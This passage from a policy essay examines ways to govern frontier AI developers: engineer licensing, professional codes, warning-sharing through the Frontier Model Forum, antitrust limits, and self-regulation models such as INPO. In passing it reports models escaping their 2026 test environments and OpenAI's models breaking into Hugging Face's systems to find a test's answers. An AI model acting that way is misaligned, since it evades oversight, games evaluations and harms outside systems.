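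Another contributor to Communications of the ACM thought that standing aside was a mistake, because licensing is political and legislators may impose it whether or not computer scientists approve, while those who take part can at least influence its content. IEEE chose to take part. Its Computer Society and its American branch, IEEE-USA, joined NSPE and the Texas board in developing an exam. C+S Engineer's *NCEES approves new P.E. exam in software engineering* reports that ten state boards wrote letters of support. The National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES), which runs the PE exams, first offered the exam in 2013.

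The first five sittings of the software engineering exam drew only 81 candidates in total, according to NCEES. NSPE's *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018) reported that only 15 people took it for the first time in April 2017, compared with 317 for chemical engineering. NCEES reviews any exam that attracts fewer than 50 first-time candidates in two consecutive sittings, and in February 2018 its board decided to end this one after April 2019.

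One obstacle to licensing software engineers was that candidates first had to pass the fundamentals exam, and IEEE-USA noted that many competent software engineers had not studied what it covered. A bigger obstacle was that few people had any reason to apply. Tim Miller of NCEES told NSPE that it was hard to get people to take an exam when state boards were not regulating the occupation. Knight and Leveson's task force had predicted that most software engineers would not need a licence and would gain little from getting one voluntarily.

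The software licence was optional for engineers employed by a company, so for them it was effectively a certificate. Its failure shows that engineers will not volunteer for exams, fees and legal liability when their employers do not ask them to. It is much weaker evidence about a mandatory licence, because no state tried one.

### How ACM and IEEE enforce their codes

ACM relied on its code of ethics instead. The code dates from 1972, and its current version, from 2018, makes the benefit of society a computing professional's first obligation. IEEE's code is more specific about danger, and its members promise to put public safety first and "to disclose promptly factors that might endanger the public or the environment". Read literally, this would oblige an IEEE member at a frontier lab to speak up about a dangerous model even if a confidentiality agreement forbade it.

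Under the procedure ACM used in 2022, since revised, complainants normally had 180 days to report a member. If the chair of the ethics committee decided a complaint was worth pursuing, an inquiry followed, with interviews and documents. If the chair found a violation and the member rejected the proposed remedy, the case went to a hearing before ACM's council or, if both sides agreed, three council members. The full council could impose a penalty only if three-quarters of all its members voted for it. Penalties ranged from a letter of admonishment to expulsion.

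ACM's leaders could also decline a complaint if another organisation had "a more substantial interest" in the matter. An AI company could claim such an interest in almost any complaint about its own products. Even if ACM took the case, it could not make the company hand over test results or let employees talk.

ACM has roughly 100,000 members, but a committee reported in Communications of the ACM in early 2023 that ACM received only five to ten complaints a year under its code. Two to five of these were within the code's scope and had enough evidence to investigate. Complaints about publications, such as plagiarism, came to about 100 a year. Sanctions under the code must be rarer than investigations, since many of ACM's investigations find no violation. Don Gotterbarn, a former chair of the ethics committee, said of discipline and expulsion under the previous code, "It didn't happen a lot"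 (Xconomy's *New Ethics Code Urges Tech Firms and Coders To Avoid Harming Society* (2018)). He said ACM would rather talk to people and help them put things right.

ACM's penalties deter few others because it does not publicise most of them. When the same committee considered telling more people about serious cases, a law firm advised that the risk of a defamation claim would be significant. ACM has also been looking into applying the code to non-members, according to its *Annual Report of the Committee on Professional Ethics* for 2023–24. However, it could not expel non-members who broke the code.

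IEEE sometimes publishes a penalty. Its *Notice to Membership* (2023) announced a member's five-year suspension and listed the member's current university affiliation. IEEE accepts no reports about members' employers, including reports about dangerous products, and advises members with such concerns to consult their own lawyer or the employer. An AI tester can therefore report a fellow member's misconduct to IEEE but not a lab's decision to skip a safety test.

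IEEE has occasionally done more for members in trouble. In 1972 the San Francisco area's new rail system, BART, fired three engineers who had warned that its automatic train control was unsafe. Later that year a train ran off the end of the track. When the engineers sued, IEEE filed a legal brief arguing that an engineer's employment includes an implied duty to practise ethically, so an employer may not fire someone for doing so. The two sides settled out of court, according to IEEE Spectrum's *IEEE Ethics*.

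IEEE's leaders then disagreed. IEEE Spectrum's *Key Milestones Missing From an Ethics Support Timeline on The Institute* reports that the main board wanted only a procedure for punishing members, while IEEE's American activities board also wanted to help those whose jobs were at risk. IEEE adopted both in 1978. Yet by 2015 its ethics committee was barred from giving members ethical advice or support, according to Engineering and Technology History Wiki's *IEEE's Concerned Ethics Volunteers CEV*, and a group of volunteers spent more than two years campaigning to reverse the restriction. A society without licensing power cannot forbid a dismissal, but it can make one harder for the employer, so this kind of support may be the most useful thing it can offer.

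### Whether reading a code changes decisions

A code without penalties could still do some good if engineers followed it. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested this with 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. Each participant imagined joining a company as lead developer. About half read that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. The others read that it was based on the ACM code, and saw a short version of the code with a link to the full text.

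All participants then faced 11 dilemmas, most of them adapted from questions that programmers had posted online about subjects such as collecting user data and being honest with customers. For each dilemma, they chose between two actions or said they were unsure. The code made no statistically significant difference to either students' or professionals' answers on any dilemma. One dilemma resembled Volkswagen's use of software to cheat emissions tests. Of the 49 professionals who had seen the code, 21 said they would build the cheating software, as did 21 of the 56 who had not.

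The sample was too small to reliably detect a moderate effect. On one question about intellectual property, 71% of the professionals with the code and 50% of those without it picked the same answer, and even that gap was not statistically significant. The comparison group had also heard that the company valued ethics, so the experiment measured only what the code's text added to a general appeal. Participants reported what they would do in an imaginary job where nobody could punish them. The result is good evidence against expecting much from a code that people read once, but the experiment didn't test what happens when engineers train with a code for years and can lose their careers for breaking it. Experiments in other occupations have had mixed results, with several finding that codes reduced unethical choices.

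More encouragingly, none of the 19 students who recognised the Volkswagen scandal said they would build the cheating software. McNamara and colleagues suggest that real cases may teach ethics better than principles do. That is plausible, but students who follow such news may already have cared more about ethics.

### Proposals to license AI engineers

Sharma wants AI engineering to have all the professional institutions that medicine has. Universities would make courses in safety, security and ethics compulsory in AI degrees, which few do now. Congress would create a licensing board, which would be federal because AI products cross state lines. Half its members could be people who do not practise AI engineering. The board would first define the occupation, which would certainly include training a model but might not include compiling the data for it. Sharma would require a licence only for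 building commercial products, so academic researchers and open-source contributors would not need one.

The board and professional associations would then write detailed technical and ethical rules for each area of use. Sharma's model is the American psychiatric profession's diagnostic manual, one edition of which took thousands of experts six years to produce. A disciplinary tribunal would hear complaints and could suspend or revoke a licence. To stop engineers from being lenient with each other, Congress could give enforcement to a separate agency such as the Federal Trade Commission.

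Licensing would also make malpractice suits against software engineers possible. American courts have refused to allow them because software engineering is not a licensed profession. In a malpractice case, the court asks whether the defendant did what competent practitioners customarily do, so an engineer who had followed accepted practice would have a good defence even if the product hurt someone. Employers would probably pay for malpractice insurance, as hospitals do, and would then have a financial reason not to order engineers to follow bad practice.

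*Setting a Higher Bar* (Sharma 2023), an earlier version of the argument, describes the licence as a shield against upper management. In the later article's example, if the profession banned the open release of highly capable models as against the public interest, Meta could not make its engineers release them. A professional body, rather than company executives, would then make one of the industry's most disputed decisions, as far as antitrust law allowed.

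The research exemption is a serious weakness in the plan. Frontier labs train and test models for months before selling them, and the danger from the models that broke out of their test environments in 2026 did not depend on anyone buying them. An engineer who builds such an environment could plausibly claim to be doing research and therefore need no licence.

In its statement on AI, NSPE calls for professional licensing standards to apply to people who design, deploy or oversee AI systems that directly affect public safety. The standards would not cover the builders of a program that writes advertisements, for example. The statement does not specify an exam, and NSPE helped to create the one that failed. Its members already hold PE licences and could gain work from such a rule, which is a reason to treat its support with some caution. Unless states also dropped the exemption for company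 employees, the change would reach few people at AI labs.

### Objections and replies

ACM's old complaint that software engineering has no settled body of knowledge applies even more strongly to AI. Knight and Leveson's task force noted that a licensing exam typically took three years to update, and that legal challenges had led examiners to use only multiple-choice questions. Each question needs one demonstrably right answer, but engineers who train frontier models often disagree about which method is best, and the favoured method may change before the next exam.

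Sharma replies that medicine also uses drugs without fully knowing how they work, and that a profession can forbid its worst practices long before it agrees on the best ones. Developers rushed out AI tools during the Covid-19 pandemic, for example. One review of 62 models for diagnosing the disease or predicting its course from chest images found none fit for clinical use, and reviewers found basic errors in how developers had trained and tested such tools. An exam could test for those errors now, but not for whether someone knows how to make a frontier model safe, because nobody has an agreed method for that. A licence would therefore do more good among people who build hospital software than at the labs whose models cause the most alarm.

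The same gap affects the malpractice suits. The task force feared that juries and insurance companies would decide what counts as good engineering, and noted that premiums in some professions reached $50,000 a year. Sharma instead expects the profession to decide, because malpractice law makes courts defer to professional custom. But where engineers have not settled on a custom, each side will find an expert to support it and the jury will have to choose.

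Critics also say that licensed professions restrict entry to protect their own incomes. Sharma accepts that this happens, and cites the finding that American cosmetologists must on average train for ten times as many days as emergency medical technicians. The proposed remedies are board members from outside the profession and enforcement of antitrust law. Knight and Leveson's task force warned that employers who badly need engineers will not accept an exam that fails many candidates, so examiners will require only minimal competence and the licence will do little to improve quality. A degree requirement would be even harder to defend, because many competent software engineers have no computing degree. A board could instead admit people on their work record, as Texas did for software engineers until 2006.

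The security expert Bruce Schneier (2024), in *Licensing AI Engineers*, saw the appeal of Sharma's idea but doubted it was feasible. Some readers who commented on the post argued that the work would move to countries that did not require a licence. Tying the licence to where a product is sold would answer part of this objection. An architect's office can have drawings made anywhere, but the building still needs approval from someone licensed where it will stand. A company that trained its models abroad could likewise be required to get a licensed engineer's approval before selling them in the United States, and few would give up that market to avoid the requirement. This would not stop people from downloading free foreign models or foreign governments from building their own.

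In a large team, it is unclear who needs the licence. The task force listed designers, coders, testers and project managers, and asked whether someone who sets up a spreadsheet is practising software engineering. Sharma draws on the Hyatt Regency case to argue that whoever gives final approval would be responsible for the whole product, from the choice of data to red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its faults. Engineering law already requires a licence only for the person who authorises a building's design, however many others worked on it.

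The comparison is weaker when it comes to checking the work. A structural engineer can recalculate the load on a beam, but whoever approves a frontier model has to rely on tests that other people ran, which cannot cover everything the model might do. A company could also look for a compliant signatory and let that person take the blame. Still, someone who could lose their career by signing has a strong reason to demand another month of testing, and no one at a lab is currently in that position. If only the signatory needs a licence, the rest of the team gains no new power to refuse an order.

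AI systems that write code make it harder for a licensed engineer to sign off on work honestly. Civil engineers already seal designs that rest on software calculations, but American engineering boards require them to have supervised and checked the work, and punish those who stamp drawings they had no part in. AI agents can produce more code in a day than a person can read in a month, so a signatory who followed the same rule would have to slow the lab to the pace of human review. If other AI systems did the checking instead, the signatory would be vouching for work that no licensed person had examined.

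## Sharing warnings and technical practice between competitors

An engineer who has to approve a model can weigh only the flaws their own lab knows about, and a competitor may have found others. Airlines, banks and computer security teams had this problem long before AI companies, and they set up ways for rivals to warn each other. In AI, the main channel belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, and so far only its six member companies use it.

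### The path of a warning

In the earlier example, a tester finds a way to get a lab's model to help grow a dangerous virus. Several people have to act before a rival lab can fix its own model, and most of them have reasons not to.

A company can warn others only about problems it has noticed. In 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems, looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion by itself and reported it to law enforcement. According to Fortune, OpenAI did not connect the activity to its own testing until days later, so it could not have warned anyone in time.

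Once the tester has reported the trick, managers and lawyers decide whether to tell anyone outside the company. A written warning proves that the company knew about the flaw, which could help someone who later sues over it. The warning may also leak to the press, and it helps competitors. Labs have no general legal duty to warn their rivals. A 2025 California law requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, but it mostly covers actual harm, stolen models and loss of control. It would usually not apply to a trick that a tester finds in-house.

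If the company decides to share its warning, someone has to remove confidential details from the full record of the test, which may show how the company's filters work or include a customer's conversations. But if they remove too much, other labs cannot reproduce the problem. In this example the record also contains advice on growing a virus, so the company needs a secure channel and recipients it trusts.

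Companies that receive a warning may still do nothing. Checking a report takes researchers away from other work, and a filter that blocks the reported trick may also block honest questions from biologists, who are paying customers. If minor reports arrive every day, the staff who read them may miss a serious one.

### Aviation, computer security and banking

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots but had no channel to warn TWA's.

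In 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, invited pilots and controllers to report their mistakes. Few trusted the offer, because the FAA could also fine them or suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over the reports and set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System. The report form has the sender's name on a detachable strip. NASA's analysts may telephone the sender for more detail before they stamp the strip and return it, and they keep no record of the name. They send alerts about urgent hazards to the FAA and others who can fix them, and they publish reports in a searchable public database.

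The stamped strip can help the pilot avoid a penalty. If the FAA later finds that the pilot broke a rule, it will usually waive the fine or suspension, provided the pilot filed within ten days and the breach was not deliberate, criminal or part of an accident. NASA now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year. The number of reports is a poor measure of how common a hazard is, because pilots have most reason to file when they think the FAA may have noticed their mistake.

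A similar system for AI would let a tester report a flaw without asking the company's lawyers. Anonymity would be harder to keep than it is for pilots, who number in the hundreds of thousands, because anyone who read a technical report about a frontier model could probably guess which lab it came from. The FAA's bargain would not work for AI testers, who have no licence to lose. They are more likely to fear being fired, so the scheme would need to protect them from their employers.

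Computer security teams rely on knowing each other. After the Morris worm, a self-copying program, disabled thousands of computers in 1988, governments, universities and companies set up emergency response teams. In 1990 some of them founded the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), which now has more than 700 member teams in over 100 countries. FIRST gives members a directory of contacts whom other members have vouched for. It also maintains the Traffic Light Protocol, a colour code senders use to show how widely a recipient may share a message. Teams contact each other directly, so nobody knows how many warnings they exchange.

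Computer security incident response teams help each other mainly because they will need help in return. When a team in Brazil traces an attack to a server in Poland, it needs someone in Poland to get the server switched off. Politics can disrupt this cooperation. The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) suspended the Chinese company Huawei in 2019 because of American export rules, and teams from Russia and Belarus in 2022. An AI scheme that tried to include Chinese labs could easily face similar problems.

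American companies also share warnings through information sharing and analysis centres, which President Clinton called for in 1998. Financial firms set up theirs in 1999, and more than twenty sectors now have one. Members send their centre malicious files, suspicious internet addresses and accounts of attacks, and its analysts can remove the sender's name before passing the material on. Banks have a reason to take part because criminals who succeed against one bank often try the same method on another. It is hard to compare how much the centres share, because a report can be anything from a single internet address to a long account of an attack.

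Many companies prefer to receive warnings without sending any. A 2015 law protected companies that shared data on cyber threats, and the Department of Homeland Security ran an automatic feed of that data. In mid-2018, roughly 190 organisations outside the federal government received the feed, but only six contributed to it. The department's inspector general later found that the volume of shared data fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022. The law made sharing safer, but companies still gained little by contributing to a feed they could read anyway.

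### The Frontier Model Forum

Amazon and Meta joined the Forum's four founding companies in May 2024, ten months after its launch. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* points out that neither Elon Musk's SpaceXAI nor any start-up is a member. Members must have the resources to develop or deploy frontier models at scale.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists one board member from each member company. Most, including Anthropic's head of global affairs and OpenAI's head of national security policy, work in policy or public affairs, and none has a title in safety research. The Forum's operating revenue was $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025, while its member companies pay some individual researchers many times as much.

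Its working groups cover biology, cyberattacks, the security of AI systems, and labs' frameworks for managing severe risks. The biology group meets regularly with outside experts. One of its papers suggests which biological safety test results developers should publish, show only to trusted experts, or keep private. Such papers help companies that want to test well, but they do not bind any member.

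The Frontier Model Forum's sharing scheme took longer to build. According to *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, members' experts and lawyers spent about a year working out what companies could share and what legal protection they needed. Meanwhile, the Forum tried out briefings on material members had already published, including jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) described by Anthropic. In March 2025 all six companies signed a voluntary agreement to share information about flaws in models, threats such as attempts to steal them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons.

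The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) says a company may use the information it receives only for listed purposes, including improving safeguards, testing models and preparing for incidents. It also acknowledges that sharing quickly loses its value if companies fear penalties, lawsuits or commercial harm. Limits on use should ease the fear of commercial harm, because a lab that reveals a weakness does not want a rival to search the report for ideas about training.

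In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* said that members had shared vulnerabilities, jailbreak collections and safety protocols, and that these had supported efforts to make their models safer. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for handling risky questions about biology and cybersecurity. It planned to invite other frontier companies to take part. The update did not say how many warnings members had exchanged, which companies had sent them or what anyone had fixed as a result.

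Outsiders can check the Forum's membership, board, papers and grants, but they cannot read the full agreement. *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* notes that they therefore cannot tell how the Forum enforces the agreement, if at all. One or two companies may be sending nearly all the warnings, as happened with the government's cyber feed. Some secrecy is unavoidable, since publishing a jailbreak would help people use it. But NASA publishes the number of reports it receives without identifying any pilots, and the Forum could likewise publish the number of warnings and the typical time to a fix.

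The best-known use of the channel concerns distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In April 2026 Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* reported that the three companies were using the Forum to help detect Chinese competitors distilling their models in breach of their terms of service. Distillation is a safety problem because the copy gains the original's abilities without its safeguards. Because it also reduces the labs' commercial lead, their cooperation here is weak evidence that they would share a warning that would only embarrass them.

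The Forum also runs the AI Safety Fund, a $12 million pool for outside research that its four founding companies and several philanthropic donors set up in late 2023. The first round gave $4 million to 12 recipients, and a second in November 2025 gave more than $5.2 million to 11. One grant supported the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions that measure how well a model can solve practical problems in a virus laboratory. Safety teams, regulators and academic researchers can all use the test. The Meridian Institute, an independent organisation, managed the fund until June 2025, when the institute announced that it was closing. The Forum then took over, so an association of AI companies now manages the money for research into the dangers of those companies' products.

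The Forum wants mandatory reporting to governments to rely on narrow definitions of an incident, written with input from the companies that would have to report. It argues that near misses should be shared through voluntary channels, because companies will share less if doing so triggers a legal duty to report. Aviation gives this argument some support, since NASA's system also depends on keeping reports away from the regulator. But airlines must also report accidents, and federal investigators can demand the evidence. The new duty would fall on the Forum's members, so they have an interest in limiting it.

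The Frontier Model Forum's executive director, Chris Meserole, told a House subcommittee in June 2026 that policymakers should strengthen existing channels before creating new ones (Meserole (2026), in *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). That would be quicker, but it would leave out developers that don't belong to any existing channel.

### Shared tools for deployment

Companies find it easier to share tools than warnings, because a good tool reflects well on the company that wrote it. The Coalition for Secure AI, which began in July 2024 under the standards organisation OASIS Open, publishes guidance and software for protecting AI systems. Its working groups cover topics such as checking where a model and its components came from, preparing security teams for attacks that use AI, and designing agents (AI systems that act on a user's behalf) that are hard for an intruder to take over. Google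 has contributed material from its security framework, including a map of the risks at each stage of building and running a model.

The Agentic AI Foundation maintains technical standards for agents. The Linux Foundation, which hosts many shared software projects, launched it in December 2025 with projects from three companies. Anthropic contributed the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect models to outside data and tools. OpenAI contributed AGENTS.md, a format for instructions to coding agents, and the payments company Block contributed an agent called goose.

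Thousands of developers had already adopted the protocol and the format voluntarily. Developers who ignore a connection standard find that their products don't work with other people's, but those who ignore a safety recommendation may notice nothing for years. A widely used protocol can still be unsafe. If it makes it easy for a malicious web page to slip instructions to an agent, every product that uses it may need protection. The foundation can fix a weakness in the shared design once, but each company still has to install the fix.

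### Antitrust law

Competing companies have to be careful about what they agree on because Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They treat a few kinds, such as fixing prices or limiting output, as illegal whatever the justification. A company that loses a private antitrust suit pays three times the damage it caused.

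In the leading case on safety, the government sued the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), which now wants licences for some people who work on AI. In the 1970s, NSPE's code of ethics forbade members to bid against each other on price, so a client had to choose an engineer before discussing the fee. NSPE argued that engineers who competed on price would cut corners, and that people would die in badly designed buildings.

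In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected NSPE's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety, calling it "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had decided that competition was good for the public, so NSPE could not defend its rule by arguing that competition was dangerous, and the Court did not need to decide whether low bids led to unsafe buildings. The ruling left professions free to adopt ethical rules that regulate competition without suppressing it.

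A sincere concern for safety is not a complete defence either. In 1980, makers of steel electrical conduit recruited 230 people to join a fire-safety association and vote against approving plastic conduit. The proposal to approve it failed by 394 votes to 390. A jury found that the leading steel company had acted at least partly from a genuine belief that plastic was unsafe, but also that it had subverted the association's procedures. The Supreme Court held in 1988 that the company could not escape liability by claiming its conduct was political lobbying.

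Sharing a warning about a jailbreak raises much less legal difficulty, because it does not stop anyone from selling anything. The Forum's members have shared such warnings since 2025 under existing law. Even so, antitrust fears limit what they discuss. According to Just Security, Meserole told Congress that members had taken "a fairly conservative approach" even to talking about how to identify distillation, and had not discussed how to counter it. Staff at the labs often say in private that company lawyers are a central reason the labs do not cooperate more. The lawyers may well be right to worry, but a company that does not want to help its rivals can also use the law as an excuse.

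### Agreements to slow down

In June 2026 Anthropic became the first frontier lab to call explicitly for a way to coordinate a worldwide pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. It said it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Such an agreement looks a lot like a limit on output. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) tested the idea against a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Under the scheme, labs would test their models for dangerous capabilities and stop work on any model that failed. Other labs would be told of the failure and stop developing similar models until researchers had dealt with the danger.

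The legal risk depends on how firmly the labs commit. If each lab decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement and a court would have little to condemn, but each lab has reason to doubt that the others will pause. If the labs sign a contract with each other, a court could find it illegal without considering its purpose. Felstead also examines a middle option, in which each lab signs a separate contract with a shared auditor, who runs the tests and decides when the labs must pause. That would be easier to defend, although one lab's failed test would still keep another lab's product off the market.

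Verification, notices and penalties for cheating would make a pause credible, but they would also help a plaintiff prove that the labs had made an agreement. A court might be more sympathetic to concerns about a catastrophic risk to the public than to NSPE's concern that low bids would lead to poor engineering. No company can count on that, and even one that eventually won could face years of litigation.

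In September 2026, an antitrust suit centred on subscribers' interests accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of coordinating to slow AI development (Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026)). Saying in public that a slowdown would be wise does not amount to agreeing to one, so the plaintiffs will need evidence beyond executives' public statements. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would also need to take care over antitrust law if its rules delayed releases.

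### Proposed exemptions

The precedent for changing antitrust law comes from cybersecurity. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which enforce antitrust law, announced that it should not prevent companies from legitimately sharing information about cyber threats. Companies still worried about private lawsuits, and in 2015 Congress passed the antitrust exemption that the government's cyber threat feed relies on. The exemption does not cover most risks from AI models. In late 2024 the two agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, and in February 2026 they asked for comments on a replacement.

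On 23 July 2026, Senator Adam Schiff's office (2026) announced a bill that goes further than the 2015 law. Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, sponsored it in the Senate. The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would let companies share information about serious AI risks, including weapons, attacks on infrastructure, foreign theft of models and loss of human control. It would also let them agree to delay or limit the training, testing or release of a model. They would have to notify the Justice Department beforehand, naming the risk and the planned restriction, but would not need its approval.

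If someone sued, the companies would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and for no other substantial purpose. The Attorney General could ask a court to stop an arrangement if the companies failed to prove this, or if the arrangement was likely to increase the risks overall. Just Security, whose authors advised the bill's sponsors, says abuse is highly unlikely with these safeguards. That is too confident about the delays, because a lab that has fallen behind gains commercially whenever its rivals stop, whatever its motives, and a court would struggle to tell whether that gain was one of them. The bill would also keep the notices secret, so customers might never learn that companies had agreed to hold a product back.

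The burden of proof could deter honest companies too, because the exemption would work only as a defence in court and a cautious lawyer could still advise against a pause. The exemption would probably do more for ordinary warnings, where a company can more easily show that safety was the only purpose. Experience with the 2015 law suggests that many companies would still read the warnings without sending any.

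Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported that senators had earlier secured a narrow antitrust exemption in the annual defence policy bill. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the administration sees the companies' request for an exemption as a bid for protection from competitors. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, surveyed antitrust experts for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) and found almost no support for a special exemption. Most preferred guidance from the agencies, possibly with quick answers to companies that ask about a particular plan. One expert warned that industries had often used safety as cover for standards that hurt competition.

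Guidance would be quicker to update as models change, but it would not stop a customer or a state attorney general from suing. Felstead prefers a law that would order developers to pause when a model crosses a defined danger threshold. Labs that obeyed it would not be conspiring with each other, so they would need no exemption for the pause itself. But Congress would have to choose the threshold and decide who checks whether a model has crossed it.

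## Inspecting companies and enforcing standards on them

A lab can ignore a warning about its own model, and a voluntary sharing scheme cannot penalise it for doing so. Some industries have dealt with this by letting a private body inspect companies and press them to improve. In nuclear power, inspectors who knew the job graded each plant, and a bad grade had consequences. The chemical industry's programme began without outside inspections or real penalties, and its members cut their pollution more slowly than companies that had never joined. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI is modelled on stockbroking, where private enforcement relies heavily on the law.

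### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, the operators misread what was happening, and about half of the reactor's core melted. The same kind of valve had stuck at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio 18 months earlier. Operators there worked out the problem in time, but nobody passed the lesson to the crew in Pennsylvania. A presidential commission told the industry to set its own safety standards and check that plants met them. That December the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in Atlanta, and every company that runs an American nuclear power plant belongs to it.

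The political scientist Joseph Rees called his study of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), because nuclear executives believed that one more bad accident could end the whole industry. Federal law also requires the owners of all the other reactors to contribute if an accident causes more damage than the plant's own insurance covers.

Roughly every two years, INPO sends a team of about 20 people to each plant for two weeks, made up of its own staff and engineers and managers on loan from other utilities. They watch operators run the plant and handle simulated emergencies, observe crews making repairs, and ask people why they work the way they do. The team members recognize common excuses because they have run plants themselves, and those on loan take good ideas back to their own utilities. The team then discusses its findings with the plant's managers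 and the utility's chief executive, and INPO grades the plant from 1 (best) to 5.

Once a year INPO gathers the utilities' chief executives and shows them the name and grade of every plant. An executive whose plant is near the bottom sits among peers who know that it endangers their own businesses. The utilities insure their plants through a company they own together, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which requires INPO membership and considers the grades when it sets premiums.

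INPO cannot close a plant, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, can, so a utility that ignores INPO risks trouble with the NRC. The public sees almost none of this, because INPO keeps its reports and grades confidential. In 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the NRC could withhold INPO reports from a campaign group that had asked for them. INPO argues that people speak more freely to inspectors who will not publish what they hear. That is probably true, but the secrecy means that people living near a plant cannot check whether the system works.

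American plants became much more reliable. INPO's president, James Ellis, testified in 2010 that the typical plant had seven automatic shutdowns a year in the early 1980s and by then usually had none. How much INPO contributed is unclear, because the NRC tightened its rules over the same years and owners learned that plants made more money when they kept running. INPO and the NRC also both missed the damage at Davis-Besse, where workers found in 2002 that acid had eaten a hole the size of a football in the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure.

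### Peach Bottom

The limits of peer pressure became clear at the Philadelphia Electric Company's Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years with little response. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the company to shut both reactors after learning that control-room operators slept and played video games on duty.

The company drew up a recovery plan that focused on the operators. INPO reviewed the plan and rejected its diagnosis. In January 1988 INPO's president, Zack Pate, told the company that senior management was the problem and that the plant was an embarrassment to the industry and the nation. Soon afterwards the company's president resigned and its chairman retired early. The NRC allowed the plant to restart in 1989.

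INPO's supporters cite the case as proof that an industry body can bring down a chief executive, but INPO did so only once the reactors were idle and the company had to convince the NRC that it had changed. Its inspectors had made the same criticism while Peach Bottom was still running, with little effect. Yet the NRC would have struggled to do INPO's part, because an agency can easily prove that an operator was asleep, while it takes people who have managed plants to say with authority that the company's leadership is at fault.

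### Responsible Care

In December 1984 gas leaked from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. Canadian chemical companies responded with a programme called Responsible Care, and the main American trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted it in 1988. Members had to accept ten principles and follow six codes of practice on subjects such as preventing pollution and running plants safely. Each company judged its own progress and reported it to the association.

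Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the results in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They followed about 3,600 American chemical facilities, owned by some 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. Federal law requires such facilities to report their toxic releases each year. King and Lenox weighted the releases by toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with the normal level for its size and type.

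Companies in Responsible Care polluted more than comparable companies outside it, and they improved more slowly. The association could cite its members' falling emissions, but emissions were falling across the whole industry, so the problem was visible only in a comparison with non-members. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit penalties, since a firm can join for the reputation and leave the expensive work to others. The association could expel members, but it is not known to have expelled any for breaking the codes in those years.

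Companies had not joined the programme at random, so the study could not show what members would have done without it. In 2013, Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to correct for this by comparing members' plants with similar plants outside the programme, using data from 1988 to 2001. They found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16%, an even worse result than the earlier study's.

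In a companion study of accidents, however, the same two economists found that members' plants had about two-thirds fewer accidents than similar plants owned by non-members. The difference between the two results makes sense because an explosion wrecks the company's own plant and may kill its workers, while most of the harm from pollution falls on other people. Shared standards seem to have helped companies do what was already in their interest. If AI labs behave similarly, they will follow standards against the theft of their models more faithfully than standards that only protect outsiders.

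The programme did help members' reputations. Michael Barnett and King found in 2008 that after it began, an accident at one chemical company did less damage to other chemical companies' share prices. A scheme can therefore reassure investors even if it doesn't improve safety.

In 2002 the association, by then called the American Chemistry Council, decided to require its members to be certified by outside auditors instead of assessing themselves. But the auditors certify a company's management system: its procedures for setting targets, measuring results and correcting mistakes. A company can have excellent procedures and still emit more than its neighbours. It is unclear from the 2013 studies whether certification helped, because their pollution data end in 2001 and their accident data in 2005.

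### The brokers' regulator

FINRA, which regulates American brokerage firms, took its present form in 2007, but its powers go back to a 1938 law that let brokers' associations police their members under federal supervision. It now oversees more than 3,000 firms and over 600,000 people. FINRA writes rules, sets the exams that brokers must pass and sends examiners to inspect firms' records.

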